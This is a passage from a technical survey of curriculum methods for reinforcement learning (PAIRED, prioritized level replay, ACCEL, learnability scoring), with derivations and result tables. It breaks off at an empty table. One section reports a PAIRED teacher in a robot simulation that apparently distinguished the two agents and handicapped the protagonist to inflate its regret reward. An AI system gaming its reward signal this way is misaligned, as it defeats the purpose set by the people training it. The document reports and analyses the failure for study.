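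It also makes the estimate positive when the agents are equally good. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, both agents solve a level half the time, and each plays four episodes. The antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, so the estimated regret averages 15/16 − 1/2, or about 0.44. The teacher therefore also earns a reward for levels that the agents solve only some of the time, though it still earns nothing for levels that neither agent ever solves.

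At the end of the round, proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, updates all three networks. The teacher gets a single reward, the estimated regret, for the whole sequence of placements. As the protagonist learns to solve the current mazes, regret on them falls and the teacher has to find others.

### Why the levels start easy

At the start of training, the protagonist fails many solvable levels, and it will learn little from the hardest of them. PAIRED favors the easier ones if the reward function gives a higher reward for finishing sooner. Jaques and Dennis explain this by considering a perfect antagonist and a protagonist that fails every level. The regret then equals the antagonist's score, which is higher in mazes with shorter solutions. With the maze reward and T = 250, failing a maze that the antagonist solves in 10 steps gives a regret of 0.96, compared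 with 0.64 for a maze it solves in 100 steps.

The teacher therefore gets the highest reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist can't solve. Once the protagonist solves it efficiently, the next easiest gives the highest reward, so the mazes get harder without anyone setting a schedule. If success scored 1 at any speed, every solvable maze that the protagonist always failed would have a regret of 1, and the teacher's reward would not favor the easy ones.

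The argument holds only if the antagonist solves the mazes quickly and the protagonist learns to do the same. A protagonist that solves easy mazes slowly still has regret on them.

### Training the agents on regret or on reward

The published algorithm trains the protagonist to minimize regret and the antagonist to maximize it, but Dennis and colleagues also tried training both agents on the ordinary maze reward. The ordinary reward worked better for learning long mazes, and they used it in the experiments that tracked how complex the mazes became. In the transfer experiments, which tested agents on new mazes, they trained both agents on regret. They trained the teacher on regret in both sets of experiments.

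The choice should in principle matter little, because the other agent's return doesn't depend on what this agent does. Subtracting it leaves the best policy on each level unchanged and only adds noise. Dennis and colleagues suspect this noise is why regret worked less well. They spread the subtraction over the episode as a penalty at each step, rather than subtracting it all at once, because an agent that received a negative total on reaching the goal might learn to avoid the goal. An agent that finishes early receives fewer of these penalties, so this version also rewards speed more strongly.

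Later work mostly uses the ordinary reward. Jiang and colleagues trained both agents on it, as did Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*.

### Results in mazes

PAIRED's teacher first built mazes with short paths and few walls, then gradually built longer ones, which the protagonist learned to solve. By the end of training, the protagonist was solving mazes whose shortest paths were about 15 steps long. Agents trained on random levels or against a minimax adversary showed no comparable growth in the length of the mazes they solved.

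For the transfer test, Dennis and colleagues trained five agents per method, each from a different random seed, and gave each agent ten trials in every test maze. They chose the training settings beforehand using a separate set of validation levels. The two hardest test mazes, Labyrinth and Maze, were designed by hand and required long routes around walls.

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
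| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

These percentages come from 50 trials per maze, but only five trained agents. Trials by the same agent are not independent, and the 40% on Labyrinth could come from two agents that always solved it and three that never did. The results show that PAIRED can produce agents that solve these mazes, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it does.

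A more serious problem with the comparison to domain randomization is that the random mazes had 25 walls, while PAIRED's teacher could place up to 50. Jiang and colleagues pointed this out, and when they gave both methods 50 walls, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. After 500 million steps, agents trained with domain randomization solved nearly all trials in most of the test mazes.

They then compared the methods with 25 walls each, using ten training runs per method and 250 million steps, a twelfth of PAIRED's original training. The average return over eight test mazes was 0.2 for PAIRED, 0.4 for domain randomization, and 0.0 for the minimax adversary. PAIRED did slightly better than domain randomization in Labyrinth, with 0.3 against 0.2, but both scored 0.0 in Maze.

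The original experiment therefore doesn't show that PAIRED beats random levels when both are allowed the same number of walls. The success with 50 random walls also weakens the explanation that random training fails because long corridors are rare. Ten-tile corridors are as rare in those mazes as calculated above, so the agents must have learned to navigate from shorter stretches of wall. PAIRED's advantage over the minimax adversary is better supported, since it appeared in both sets of experiments and follows from the theory.

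### When the teacher gets no useful signal

PAIRED's results depend heavily on how the teacher builds a maze. Dennis and colleagues also tried a teacher that moved through the 169 tiles in order, choosing at each one whether to place the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Agents trained this way solved mazes with shortest paths of about 2 steps, instead of about 15. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained teacher of this kind produces mostly impossible mazes, on which neither agent can learn, so regret stays at zero.

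Too many walls are unlikely to be the reason. If the untrained teacher in the tile-by-tile version chooses its four actions about equally often, it puts walls on about 42 tiles. Fifty random placements in the original version cover about 43, since some land on occupied tiles. The versions differ more in where the agent and goal end up. In the tile-by-tile version, placing either one again moves it to the current tile, so an untrained teacher tends to leave both within a few tiles of each other near the last corner. Many early mazes would then be trivial, and the teacher would rarely produce a long one. Whichever explanation is right, it helps to check which mazes the teacher produces before training.

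The antagonist can cause a similar problem. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on keeping systems out of unsafe states, points out that the antagonist also fails at first under conditions that are hard but feasible. Both agents then get the same return, so the estimated regret is zero, as it is on an impossible level. PAIRED therefore can't distinguish an impossible level from one that is too hard for both of its agents, and only partly resolves the ambiguity that POET handles with thresholds. The same paper describes an alternative, FARR, which trains a policy to near-optimality for every setting it evaluates. This gives a much better estimate of regret, but the training required limits how many settings it can cover.

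An antagonist that stops improving also limits the protagonist, because the teacher gets no reward for levels too hard for the antagonist. Gur and colleagues ran into these difficulties when they trained agents to fill in forms on websites that a teacher assembled from 40 building blocks, such as text boxes and menus. Agents trained with the original PAIRED failed to learn the task. Gur and colleagues attribute this partly to the two agents scoring almost the same early on, which left the teacher's reward close to zero.

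They made two changes. In the version they call Flexible PAIRED, neither agent is permanently the antagonist. If the agents' returns are R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub>, the teacher's reward is

max(R<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>2</sub>) − (R<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub>)/2 = |R<sub>1</sub> − R<sub>2</sub>|/2,

so it can gain from either agent's weaknesses. This is still zero when both agents fail equally, so they also encouraged the teacher to use fewer building blocks while the better agent was scoring badly, and more as it improved. With both changes, the agents succeeded in more than 80% of the easiest test tasks.

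In mazes, Dennis and colleagues found that the flexible rule and larger populations of agents both did worse than a fixed antagonist. They attribute this to the joint-response assumption, since a teacher can't coordinate with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing. Another possible reason is that their best fixed-antagonist runs already replaced negative regret estimates with zero, which may have given those runs part of the flexible rule's benefit.

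### When the teacher can tell the agents apart

The regret estimate is fair only if both agents face the same level. In a maze they always do, because the teacher finishes building before either agent moves. If the teacher can act during the episode, the agents may face different levels.

In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected behavior in AI systems, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an early attempt to use PAIRED on a simulated robot. The teacher could change the resistance of a joint while an agent was moving. The teacher appeared to tell the two agents apart, and applied stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist. This raised the measured regret without finding any real weakness in the protagonist, and training failed.

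The researchers never established how the teacher did this. The agents may have moved differently, so that the robot's state revealed which one was playing. In the published hopper experiment, the teacher couldn't tell the agents apart this way, because it saw only the time step and both agents received the same torques. However, such a teacher can't test how an agent copes with a disturbance that responds to its movements.

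### Stabilizing PAIRED

Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) made the most systematic attempt to fix PAIRED in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*. They trace PAIRED's poor results to two main problems. First, the teacher often settles on a narrow set of designs before it has explored the alternatives. With 25 walls to place, it makes 27 placements on a grid of 169 tiles before it receives any reward, and both agents keep changing in the meantime. In their runs, the original teacher used fewer and fewer walls and often built empty mazes. Second, the protagonist can fall behind the antagonist and never catch up, as happened on simple tracks in car racing.

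They added an entropy bonus, which rewards a network for keeping its choices varied, to keep the teacher exploring, and gave the agents the same bonus. They also used behavioral cloning to help a protagonist that had fallen behind. At regular intervals, they penalized the protagonist for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its action probabilities and the antagonist's. In the two-way version, the antagonist also imitated the protagonist.

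They tested the resulting agents on 12 mazes, with five training runs per method and 100 episodes per run in each maze. The table gives the average share of episodes solved. Its last row shows two methods that don't train a teacher network. Robust prioritized level replay selects high-regret levels from random ones, and ACCEL also edits the levels it selects.

| Method | Trained with 25 walls | Trained with 0 to 60 walls |
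|---|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| One-way cloning | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Two-way cloning | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Entropy bonus and one-way cloning | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Entropy bonus and two-way cloning | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Method without a trained teacher | 0.64 (robust replay) | 0.61 (ACCEL) |

The entropy bonus is the only change that helped in both settings on its own. Cloning was less reliable. With 25 walls, agents trained with one-way cloning alone never solved five of the 12 mazes, but one-way cloning and the entropy bonus together made the best version of PAIRED. That version came close to robust replay, and the difference is within the experiment's uncertainty. With 0 to 60 walls, no version with a trained teacher quite reached ACCEL's average, though ACCEL trained for more environment steps (400 million against 250 million).

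Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the trained teacher with random edits to stored levels, but kept the two agents to measure regret. With 0 to 60 walls, this version's average solve rate was 0.50, or 0.36 with the flexible choice of antagonist, which agrees with the earlier finding that a fixed antagonist works better in mazes. Adding one-way cloning raised the solve rate to 0.79 over ten runs, which is PAIRED's best maze result and slightly above ACCEL's 0.75. Adding the entropy bonus as well lowered it to 0.61.

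Small differences in these results mean little, because ACCEL averaged 0.61 in the five-run experiment and 0.75 in the ten-run experiment on the same 12 mazes. That difference is larger than many of the gaps between methods. Mediratta and colleagues also chose their settings using three of the 12 test mazes, which may have raised the scores of the modified versions.

Part of the improvement may come from restoring the teacher's entropy bonus, which Dennis and colleagues used in their transfer experiments. The "original PAIRED" in the table has no such bonus because it uses Jiang and colleagues' default settings, which may partly explain why PAIRED did poorly against random levels in their 25-wall comparison. Mediratta and colleagues did not include domain randomization in their maze tests, so they did not directly test whether the best version of PAIRED beats it. It probably does, because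 robust replay beat random levels in the 25-wall comparison and the best version of PAIRED came close to robust replay.

Trained teachers have not overtaken the simpler methods since then. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) acknowledges that cloning and entropy bonuses help, but reports that teachers trained by reinforcement learning still tend to do worse than methods that replay stored levels. *PACE* (2026) presents replay as a way to avoid the inefficiency of training an antagonist. In PAIRED, both agents play every maze, so about half of their combined experience goes to training the antagonist, which nobody intends to use.

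## Searching for high-regret levels: prioritized level replay and ACCEL

A teacher can also search for high-regret levels. It draws levels at random, estimates the student's regret on each, stores those with the highest estimates, and has the student replay them. This requires no level-building network or antagonist, because the estimates come from the student's own episodes. Search also adapts faster because it can switch to a different stored level in the next episode, while a trained teacher changes its designs through many small updates.

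### Prioritized level replay

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) introduced this approach for environments that generate each level from a random seed. Its method, PLR, treats the generator as a black box and only needs to be able to return to earlier levels, which it does by storing their seeds.

At the start of each episode, PLR randomly chooses whether the student plays a new level or replays an old one. After the episode, it scores the level by how much the student could still learn from it. If the supply of levels is unlimited, PLR keeps a buffer of fixed size. Once the buffer is full, a new level replaces the stored level with the lowest replay probability if the new one scores higher.

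The score comes from a network that most reinforcement-learning algorithms train anyway. This network, the critic, predicts the return v(s) that the student will collect from its current state s. If the student receives reward r<sub>t</sub> and moves to state s<sub>t+1</sub>, the critic's one-step error is

δ<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + γv(s<sub>t+1</sub>) − v(s<sub>t</sub>),

where γ is the discount factor. PLR combines the errors from step t onward into

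A<sub>t</sub> = δ<sub>t</sub> + γλδ<sub>t+1</sub> + (γλ)²δ<sub>t+2</sub> + …

and the level's score is the average of |A<sub>t</sub>| over the episode. If λ = 1, A<sub>t</sub> is simply the return that the student collected from step t onward minus the return that the critic predicted. A smaller λ gives later errors less weight, which makes the estimate less noisy.

The critic tends to predict well on levels that the student always solves or always fails. Its errors are largest where the student's results are still changing, so levels at the limit of the student's ability should get the highest scores.

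PLR then ranks the levels by score and gives the level of rank k a probability P<sub>S</sub> proportional to (1/k)<sup>1/β</sup>. A smaller β concentrates replay on the top ranks. Scores also go out of date, because the student keeps learning after the episode that produced them. PLR therefore mixes in a second distribution, P<sub>C</sub>, which is proportional to the number of episodes since the student last played the level:

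P<sub>replay</sub> = (1 − ρ)P<sub>S</sub> + ρP<sub>C</sub>.

The table works this out for a buffer of four levels with ρ = 0.1.

| Level | Score | Episodes since last played | P<sub>C</sub> | P<sub>S</sub>, β = 0.5 | P<sub>replay</sub>, β = 0.5 | P<sub>replay</sub>, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 2 | 5% | 70.2% | 63.7% | 90.4% |
| b | 0.25 | 8 | 20% | 17.6% | 17.8% | 2.1% |
| c | 0.10 | 10 | 25% | 7.8% | 9.5% | 2.5% |
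| d | 0.02 | 20 | 50% | 4.4% | 9.0% | 5.0% |

At β = 0.5, level d has the lowest score but gets replayed almost as often as level c because its score is the oldest. The last column uses the settings that Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel chose for their main experiments, β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1. With these settings, the top-ranked level gets almost all of the score-based probability, and the other levels' chances of replay depend almost entirely on staleness. This works because the top level's score falls as the student masters it, and another level then takes its place.

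Both the score and staleness terms are necessary. Jiang reports that sampling by either one alone did considerably worse than sampling the training levels uniformly. With β = 0.1, sampling by score alone almost always picks the top-ranked level, so a level that got a low score after one unrepresentative episode would hardly ever be sampled again.

### Results on Procgen

The main test was Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. For each game, the researchers trained agents for 25 million steps on 200 levels and then tested them on levels they had never seen. With the average test return under uniform sampling set to 100%, PLR reached 128%. This was about the same as the best earlier method, UCB-DrAC (130%), which alters the images the agent sees during training. The two methods combined reached 176%. On harder versions of the games, with 200 million training steps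 and no retuning, PLR reached 135% and the combination 183%.

A few games account for much of these averages. PLR nearly tripled the return on BigFish, from 3.7 to 10.9, and excluding that game lowers its average gain from 28% to about 17%. BigFish and Dodgeball contribute about two-thirds of the combined method's 76% gain. PLR's improvement was statistically significant on 10 of the 16 games, and its average return on the Maze game did not change.

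Smaller experiments in grid worlds provide evidence that PLR orders levels by difficulty. The researchers could sort these levels by features that PLR had no access to, such as the number of rooms. As training progressed, PLR shifted its replay probability toward harder levels. In one of these environments, a useful ordering appeared only after about 4,000 updates. But an agent that replayed 6,000 levels there had a higher final test return than one that sampled uniformly from all of the roughly 4 billion levels.

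### From prediction error to regret

The size of the critic's error can be a poor substitute for regret when a level is impossible to solve. Suppose a maze's goal is walled in, but the maze looks ordinary from where the student starts. The critic predicts success and the student fails, so the error is large. Because neither observes the whole grid, the critic may keep making the same error, and the maze may keep its high score.

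Jiang and colleagues, in the paper that also retested PAIRED with 25 walls, add that the original score can push training toward policies with highly variable returns. They replaced it with two estimates of regret. Positive value loss counts only the steps on which the student did better than the critic predicted:

(1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> max(A<sub>t</sub>, 0).

Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, compares the critic's predictions with the highest return R<sub>max</sub> that the student has ever achieved on the level:

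(1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> (R<sub>max</sub> − v(s<sub>t</sub>)).

When rewards arrive throughout an episode, Jiang and colleagues use only the first prediction, so the score becomes R<sub>max</sub> − v(s<sub>0</sub>).

The next table compares the scores at the first step of an episode, with λ = 1 and no discounting.

| Level | Critic predicts | Return this time | Best return so far | Absolute error | Positive value loss | MaxMC |
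|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled in, but looks solvable | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Solved slowly now, once solved fast | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Solvable, but never solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both new scores correctly rate the sealed maze at zero or below. They differ on the second level. Positive value loss measures how far the latest return exceeded what the critic expects of the current policy, so it is small once the critic expects mediocre play. MaxMC still reflects the earlier success after the student's performance has dropped. On the third level, true regret could be close to 1, but all three scores are zero, just as PAIRED's estimate is zero when both agents fail. (Whether the scores track regret on other levels is a separate question.)

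### Two teachers and a bound on regret

PLR effectively gives the student two teachers, a generator that produces random levels and a curator that picks stored levels with high regret. Jiang and colleagues analyze this as a game in which the curator chooses the level with probability p and the generator with probability 1 − p. The student maximizes its average return over both kinds of level, so it may give up robustness to do well on random ones.

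The loss in robustness has a limit. Suppose all expected returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, and let R* be the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. Then at a Nash equilibrium of this game, the student's worst-case regret is at most

R* + 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p).

To see why, let π be the student's policy at equilibrium and π* a minimax-regret policy. Write V<sub>C</sub>(π) for the average return of π on the curator's levels, V<sub>G</sub>(π) for its average return on the generator's levels, and

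M(π) = pV<sub>C</sub>(π) + (1 − p)V<sub>G</sub>(π)

for the quantity that the student maximizes. V<sub>C</sub> and V<sub>G</sub> can differ by at most B⁺ − B⁻, so M(π) is within (1 − p)(B⁺ − B⁻) of V<sub>C</sub>(π), and the same holds for π*. Because π maximizes M, M(π) ≥ M(π*). Therefore

V<sub>C</sub>(π) ≥ M(π) − (1 − p)(B⁺ − B⁻)
≥ M(π*) − (1 − p)(B⁺ − B⁻)
≥ V<sub>C</sub>(π*) − 2(1 − p)(B⁺ − B⁻).

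On the curator's levels, then, the regret of π exceeds that of π* by at most 2(1 − p)(B⁺ − B⁻). The regret of π* is at most R* on any level, so the regret of π on the curator's levels is at most R* + 2(1 − p)(B⁺ − B⁻). The curator plays only levels on which π has its highest regret, so this is also a bound on the worst-case regret of π.

This version follows the proof in the appendix of Jiang and colleagues' paper. The corollary in their main text reverses the inequality, giving a lower bound, and in the discussion they recommend setting p to 0, although the error term vanishes only at p = 1. Both mistakes also appear in Jiang's thesis.

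The bound is informative only when the curator chooses most of the levels. At p = 0.9, it allows extra regret of one-fifth of the range of returns. At p = 0.5, the value Jiang and colleagues used in their experiments, it allows extra regret equal to the whole range, which no policy can exceed.

An example adapted from their appendix shows that random levels can do real harm. Returns run from 0 to 100, and the level space contains two special levels, X and Y, among many ordinary ones. One specialist policy scores 100 on X, another scores 100 on Y, and each scores 0 on every other level. Two generalist policies score just over 25 on every ordinary level. One of them also scores just over 50 on X and 0 on Y, and the other scores 0 on X and just over 50 on Y.

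An even mix of the two specialists has a worst-case regret of 50, the lowest possible. Suppose half of the student's levels come from a curator that alternates between X and Y, and the other half are random and so almost always ordinary. A specialist averages 50 on the curator's levels and 0 on the random ones, or 25 overall. A generalist averages just over 25 on each kind. The student therefore learns to mix the generalists, and its regret on X and Y is almost 75.

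If the student trained only on the curator's levels, the specialists would average 50 and the generalists 25, so the student would choose the specialists. For this reason, robust PLR updates the student's policy only on replayed levels. The student still plays random levels so that the algorithm can score them, but it doesn't learn from them. This makes p effectively 1 for learning, so the student has a minimax-regret policy at equilibrium.

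The drawback is that the student learns nothing from many episodes. With a replay rate of one half, robust PLR makes half as many updates as PLR for the same number of steps. The guarantee also assumes that the curator has access to the true regret and can choose any level in the level space. In practice, it has only estimates of regret and can choose only levels that the generator has already produced. If the generator almost never produces a long open corridor, the curator is unlikely to have one to replay.

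### Results in mazes and car racing

Jiang and colleagues also combined replay with PAIRED in a method called REPAIRED. PAIRED's trained teacher replaces the random generator, and the protagonist and antagonist each have their own buffer. Both agents play the teacher's new mazes without learning from them and train only on replayed ones. Since the teacher and the curator both maximize regret, this method also leads to a minimax-regret policy at equilibrium.

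The table adds the replay methods to the earlier 25-wall comparison. It gives average returns in the test mazes after 250 million steps, except in the last row.

| Method | Labyrinth | Maze | Average over eight mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax adversary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Domain randomization | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| REPAIRED | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| PLR | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
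| Robust PLR | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Robust PLR, 500 million steps | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Both versions of PLR did better than the PAIRED agents that Dennis and colleagues had trained for 3 billion steps. Both also found longer mazes than PAIRED's teacher did in the same time, even though their generator never changed. The robust PLR agents learned to solve mazes by roughly following the wall on their right.

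In this experiment, PLR and robust PLR used the same score, MaxMC, so they differ only in whether the student learns from new levels. After 250 million steps, the gap between them is within the experiment's uncertainty. It becomes statistically significant when both have made the same number of policy updates, which takes robust PLR twice as many steps. On the same type of processor, 250 million steps took about 40 hours with domain randomization, 100 with PLR, and 160 with PAIRED. Jiang and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal computing time.

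Their second test was a driving game in which the agent sees the track from above as a small color image. A full lap earns 1,000 points, spread evenly along the track, and every time step loses the agent 0.1 points. The teacher designs a closed track by placing up to 12 control points for a smooth curve. After 5 million training steps, the researchers tested the agents on copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which are too intricate to draw with 12 control points.

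| Method | Average return on 20 circuits |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 293 |
| Domain randomization | 341 |
| PLR | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 534 |

Robust PLR's lead over PLR is clearer here than in the mazes, even though it made only half as many updates. It had the best average, or tied for the best, on every circuit. Still, 534 points is only a little more than half the score for a full lap.

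PAIRED did far worse than domain randomization, which trains on random tracks. Its teacher found tracks on which the antagonist happened to drive better than the protagonist, and training on them made the protagonist worse. The tracks grew simpler over time, and eventually the protagonist could no longer drive even the game's standard ones. Replay reduced this problem, but REPAIRED still scored below domain randomization. Domain randomization is a strong baseline in this game because the agent earns reward all along the track, so it can learn something from almost any layout. Some random tracks also include hairpin turns.

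The researchers also tested AttentionAgent, the best published agent for this game at the time, which averaged 477 after 8.2 billion steps of training. Robust PLR's average is higher, but AttentionAgent scored higher on 10 of the 20 circuits, including Monaco, where it scored 835 to Robust PLR's 486. The comparison is rough because the AttentionAgent result comes from a single trained agent.

### ACCEL: editing the stored levels

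PLR discards most of what it learns about the level space. When it finds a maze with a useful corridor, it can replay that maze, but the next new maze is again completely random. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, added a step that changes stored levels a little at a time. They call the method ACCEL, for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels. It works as follows:

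1. A generator produces simple levels, such as empty rooms. The student plays them without learning from them, and those with high estimated regret go into a buffer.
2. In most episodes, ACCEL picks a stored level by the same rule as PLR, and the student trains on it.
3. ACCEL copies that level and makes a few random edits. In a maze it adds or removes walls or moves the goal.
4. The student plays the edited copy without learning from it.
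5. ACCEL rescores the original and scores the copy, and keeps each of them only if its score is high enough.

The main experiments used positive value loss as the score. ACCEL made five edits at a time in mazes and three in an obstacle-course environment. Because the student trains only on replayed levels, ACCEL has the same guarantee at equilibrium as robust PLR.

Editing can build structures that random sampling almost never produces. About one random maze in 8,500 contains an open five-tile corridor. Extending that corridor to ten tiles requires ten more walls in particular places. Suppose each edit adds or removes a wall on a random tile, and the search keeps every change that extends the corridor and rejects every change that damages it. With five edits per copy, the search would need a few hundred copies to reach ten tiles, while random sampling would need about 110 billion mazes.

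This calculation assumes that every intermediate maze scores high enough to stay in the buffer. ACCEL depends on a similar assumption, stated by Parker-Holder and colleagues, that regret changes smoothly as a level changes, so levels a few edits apart have similar regret. That is often false in a maze, where one added wall can seal off the goal and reduce regret from its maximum to zero. But ACCEL scores each copy before the student trains on it, so a bad edit wastes only one episode. If most edits were like this, ACCEL would be no more efficient than random search.

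The levels got harder as the student improved. In one lineage the researchers traced, student versions saved at four points in training could all solve the 27th-generation maze, but only the two latest did well on the 63rd-generation maze.

### Tests in larger mazes

Parker-Holder and colleagues trained five agents per method in mazes with up to 60 walls and tested them in 12 unfamiliar ones. ACCEL's agents solved 90% of trials on average, compared with 71% for robust PLR and 62% for domain randomization. The 90% may be somewhat high, since ACCEL scored lower in both later experiments by Mediratta and colleagues.

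To isolate the effect of editing, the researchers replaced ACCEL's edited copies with an equal number of new random mazes. After half the usual training, the average success rate was 58% instead of 79%, so the gain doesn't come simply from scoring more levels. When a network trained by reinforcement learning chose the edits, the success rate was 74%, so random edits worked at least as well. This is consistent with PAIRED's difficulties with trained teachers.

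The same agents then faced random mazes on a 51×51 grid, which has more than 11 times the area of the 15×15 training grid (outer border included), with a limit of over 5,000 steps. ACCEL's agents solved 53% of them and robust PLR's solved 25%, while the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the wall on their left, which always leads to the goal if all the walls are connected. So a larger maze of this kind tests how consistently an agent applies one simple rule, and the agent doesn't need a map to pass. On a 101×101 grid, the success rates were 8% for ACCEL and 4% each for PLR and domain randomization.

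### Tests on obstacle courses

The strongest evidence for ACCEL comes from experiments with the two-legged walker that POET used. In the version closest to POET's, five parameters set the stump heights, gap widths and ground roughness. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained ten agents per method for 50,000 updates. The table gives the share of test courses the agents completed. ALP-GMM is an earlier curriculum method that samples levels where the student's performance has been changing fastest.

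| Test courses | PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Gaps | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs (absent from training) | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Standard hard course | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Extreme courses | 1% | 2% | 12% |

An extreme course combines tall stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground, each beyond a threshold taken from the POET experiments. ACCEL solved only about one in eight of these, but that is at least six times as many as the other two methods. It also led by a wide margin on every other kind of course except gaps, where ALP-GMM did about as well.

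The researchers also ran a version with eight parameters, which includes stairs in training. They trained a separate agent directly on the standard hard course for a billion steps, and it scored 239. ACCEL's agents averaged 236 on that course, so training on many other courses seems to have lowered their score only slightly. PAIRED and the minimax adversary scored below zero. Many random courses in this version are far too hard for a beginner, and an agent that trains on them can learn to stand still to avoid the penalty for falling.

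### How much the easy start contributes

Unlike PLR, ACCEL edits levels and starts from simple ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Parker-Holder and colleagues ran a version of ACCEL that starts from the same random levels as PLR.

| Method | Mazes: average success | Walker: average return |
|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | 71% | 103 |
| ACCEL, random start | 88% | 141 |
| ACCEL, simple start | 90% | 203 |

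In mazes, editing accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On the walker's courses, the simple start matters more, since editing adds 38 points and the simple start adds another 62. This agrees with Gilewicz and colleagues' finding that easy random levels often match adaptive methods on simulated legged robots. In the walker experiment, only ACCEL had a simple start, so the results don't show how much of ACCEL's lead PLR could have closed with one.

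Starting with simple levels also requires the designer to know which levels are easy for the student. An empty room is an easy maze, but the researchers point out that in hide-and-seek, a room with fewer objects can be harder to play in. Editing also doesn't guarantee variety, since many of the stored levels may descend from the same few ancestors.

### The comparison with POET

Parker-Holder and colleagues argue that ACCEL produces courses about as hard as POET's with a small fraction of the computation. They put ACCEL's share of POET's environment steps at less than 0.05% in their introduction but at less than 0.5% in their results section.

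The second figure is the plausible one. According to *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, a run lasted up to 25,200 iterations with up to 20 courses. Each iteration used 512 episodes per course, and an episode could last up to 2,000 steps. Multiplying these gives at most about 520 billion training steps. ACCEL used 2.07 billion steps for 30,000 updates, 0.4% of that maximum.

The exact share is uncertain because many of POET's episodes must have ended early, which would raise ACCEL's share, and POET also spent steps testing whether agents could transfer between courses, which would lower it. But a share of 0.05% would require POET to have taken more than 4 trillion steps, eight times the maximum for its training. The direct comparison of course difficulty also ran for 50,000 updates instead of 30,000. At the same rate, that is about 3.5 billion steps, or 0.7% of POET's training maximum.

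Part of this saving comes from the learning algorithm rather than the choice of levels. POET trained its agents with an evolutionary method that runs 512 slightly altered copies of an agent for each update, while ACCEL used proximal policy optimization, which typically learns from far fewer steps. A fair comparison of the two ways of choosing levels would use the same learning algorithm for both.

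ACCEL also differs from POET in that it trains one agent for all courses instead of a specialist for each. Parker-Holder and colleagues recreated the settings of six extreme courses that POET's specialists had solved, and ACCEL's agents succeeded in 0% to 12% of trials, depending on the course. Nine of the ten agents solved at least one of the six courses at least once in 100 attempts. The specialists had an easier task, because each had to master only one fixed layout, while ACCEL's agents faced a new layout in every trial.

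## Training on levels the agent solves about half the time

PLR and ACCEL need accurate scores to work well, but their scores depend on a critic that may predict badly. Another approach replaces estimated regret with a score based on the student's measured success rate. The teacher runs the student on a level several times, records the share p of attempts that succeed, and scores the level by its learnability, p(1−p). This score is zero if the student always or never solves the level, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the student solves it half the time.

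### Where the formula comes from

In *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) started from the idea in educational psychology that people learn most from tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for them. They derived a formula from a very simple case, in which the student chooses once between an action that reaches the goal and one that does nothing, and picks the right action with probability p. The student learns by REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that strengthens an action in proportion to the return that followed it.

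A failed attempt earns nothing, so it changes nothing. A success raises the student's preference for the right action by η(1−p), where η is the learning rate, and lowers its preference for the other action by the same amount. Successes happen with probability p, so the expected change from one attempt is

p × 2η(1−p) = 2ηp(1−p).

The student's expected gain is the same at a success rate of p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9. It succeeds much less often at 0.1 but learns much more from each success.

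The general rule scores a level by p(p* − p), the student's success rate multiplied by its regret, where p* is the success rate of the best possible policy. Nobody knows p* in advance, so Tzannetos and colleagues set it to 1. This can make the score too high when the outcome depends on luck. If even the best policy solves a level only half the time, the level gets the maximum score when the student already plays it as well as possible.

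p(1−p) is also the variance of an outcome that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the student's results are. The table compares it with true regret on a solvable level where success scores 1 at any speed and failure scores 0.

| Success rate p | Learnability p(1−p) | True regret 1−p | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
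| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between regret and learnability is (1−p)². It is close to zero for levels that the student usually solves and largest for solvable levels that it never solves, where regret is at its maximum and learnability is zero.

Tzannetos and colleagues tested each factor of the formula separately. In one task the agent steered a point through a gate, and in the other it used simple commands to turn one grid pattern into another. Both tasks rewarded only success. The table shows average success rates on the training tasks after a million training steps.

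| How the teacher weighted tasks | Gate | Grid patterns |
|---|---|---|
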